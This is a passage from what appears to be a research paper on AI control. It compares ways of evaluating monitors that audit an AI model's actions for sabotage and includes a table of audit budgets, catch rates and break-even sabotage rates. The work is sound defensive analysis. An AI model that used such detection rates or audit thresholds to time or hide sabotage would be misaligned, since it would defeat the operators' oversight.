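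People who assume that an attack will happen report the monitor's hit rate at a fixed budget or false-alarm rate, as Debsarkar and Nahata did for backdoors. This doesn't require a prior probability of attack, so people who disagree about the odds can use the same result. For a strategic adversary, they can report the lowest hit rate across the kinds of sabotage it might choose, instead of an average. But the hit rate doesn't show whether the monitor is worth using.

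An analysis can assume an attack without predicting one. Avenhaus argues that to show that a state will keep to a treaty, you have to work out what would happen if it didn't. He is answering officials who object that arms control models always allow for a state breaking a treaty it has ratified. An AI company can likewise ask how its monitor would perform against a saboteur without claiming that its model is one.

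Both approaches rank actions by likelihood ratio, so they can differ only in how far down the ranking to audit. They give the same threshold whenever the last audit in the budget is worth its cost. The table shows how much sabotage an operator in the running example would have to expect for that last audit to be worth its cost, if the base rate doesn't change with the threshold.

| Audit budget | Sabotage caught | Both use the whole budget if expected acts per million actions exceed |
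|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 75% | 33 |
| 10% | 85% | 76 |

With a budget of 0.1%, people should choose the same threshold whether they expect two acts per million actions, expect 200, or assume an attack. With a budget of 5%, someone who expects two acts per million should leave most of the budget unused.

The approaches are also easy to combine. Monitor developers can publish hit rates at several budgets, and each operator can then work out how common sabotage would have to be for the audits to pay for themselves. At a budget of 0.1%, a million actions require $100,000 of audits, which catch 22% of sabotage. If *L* is $1 million, the operator breaks even at about one act of sabotage per 2.2 million actions. If *L* is $100 million, the break-even rate is about one per 220 million. Deterrence would lower these rates, because preventing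 an attempt also averts a loss.
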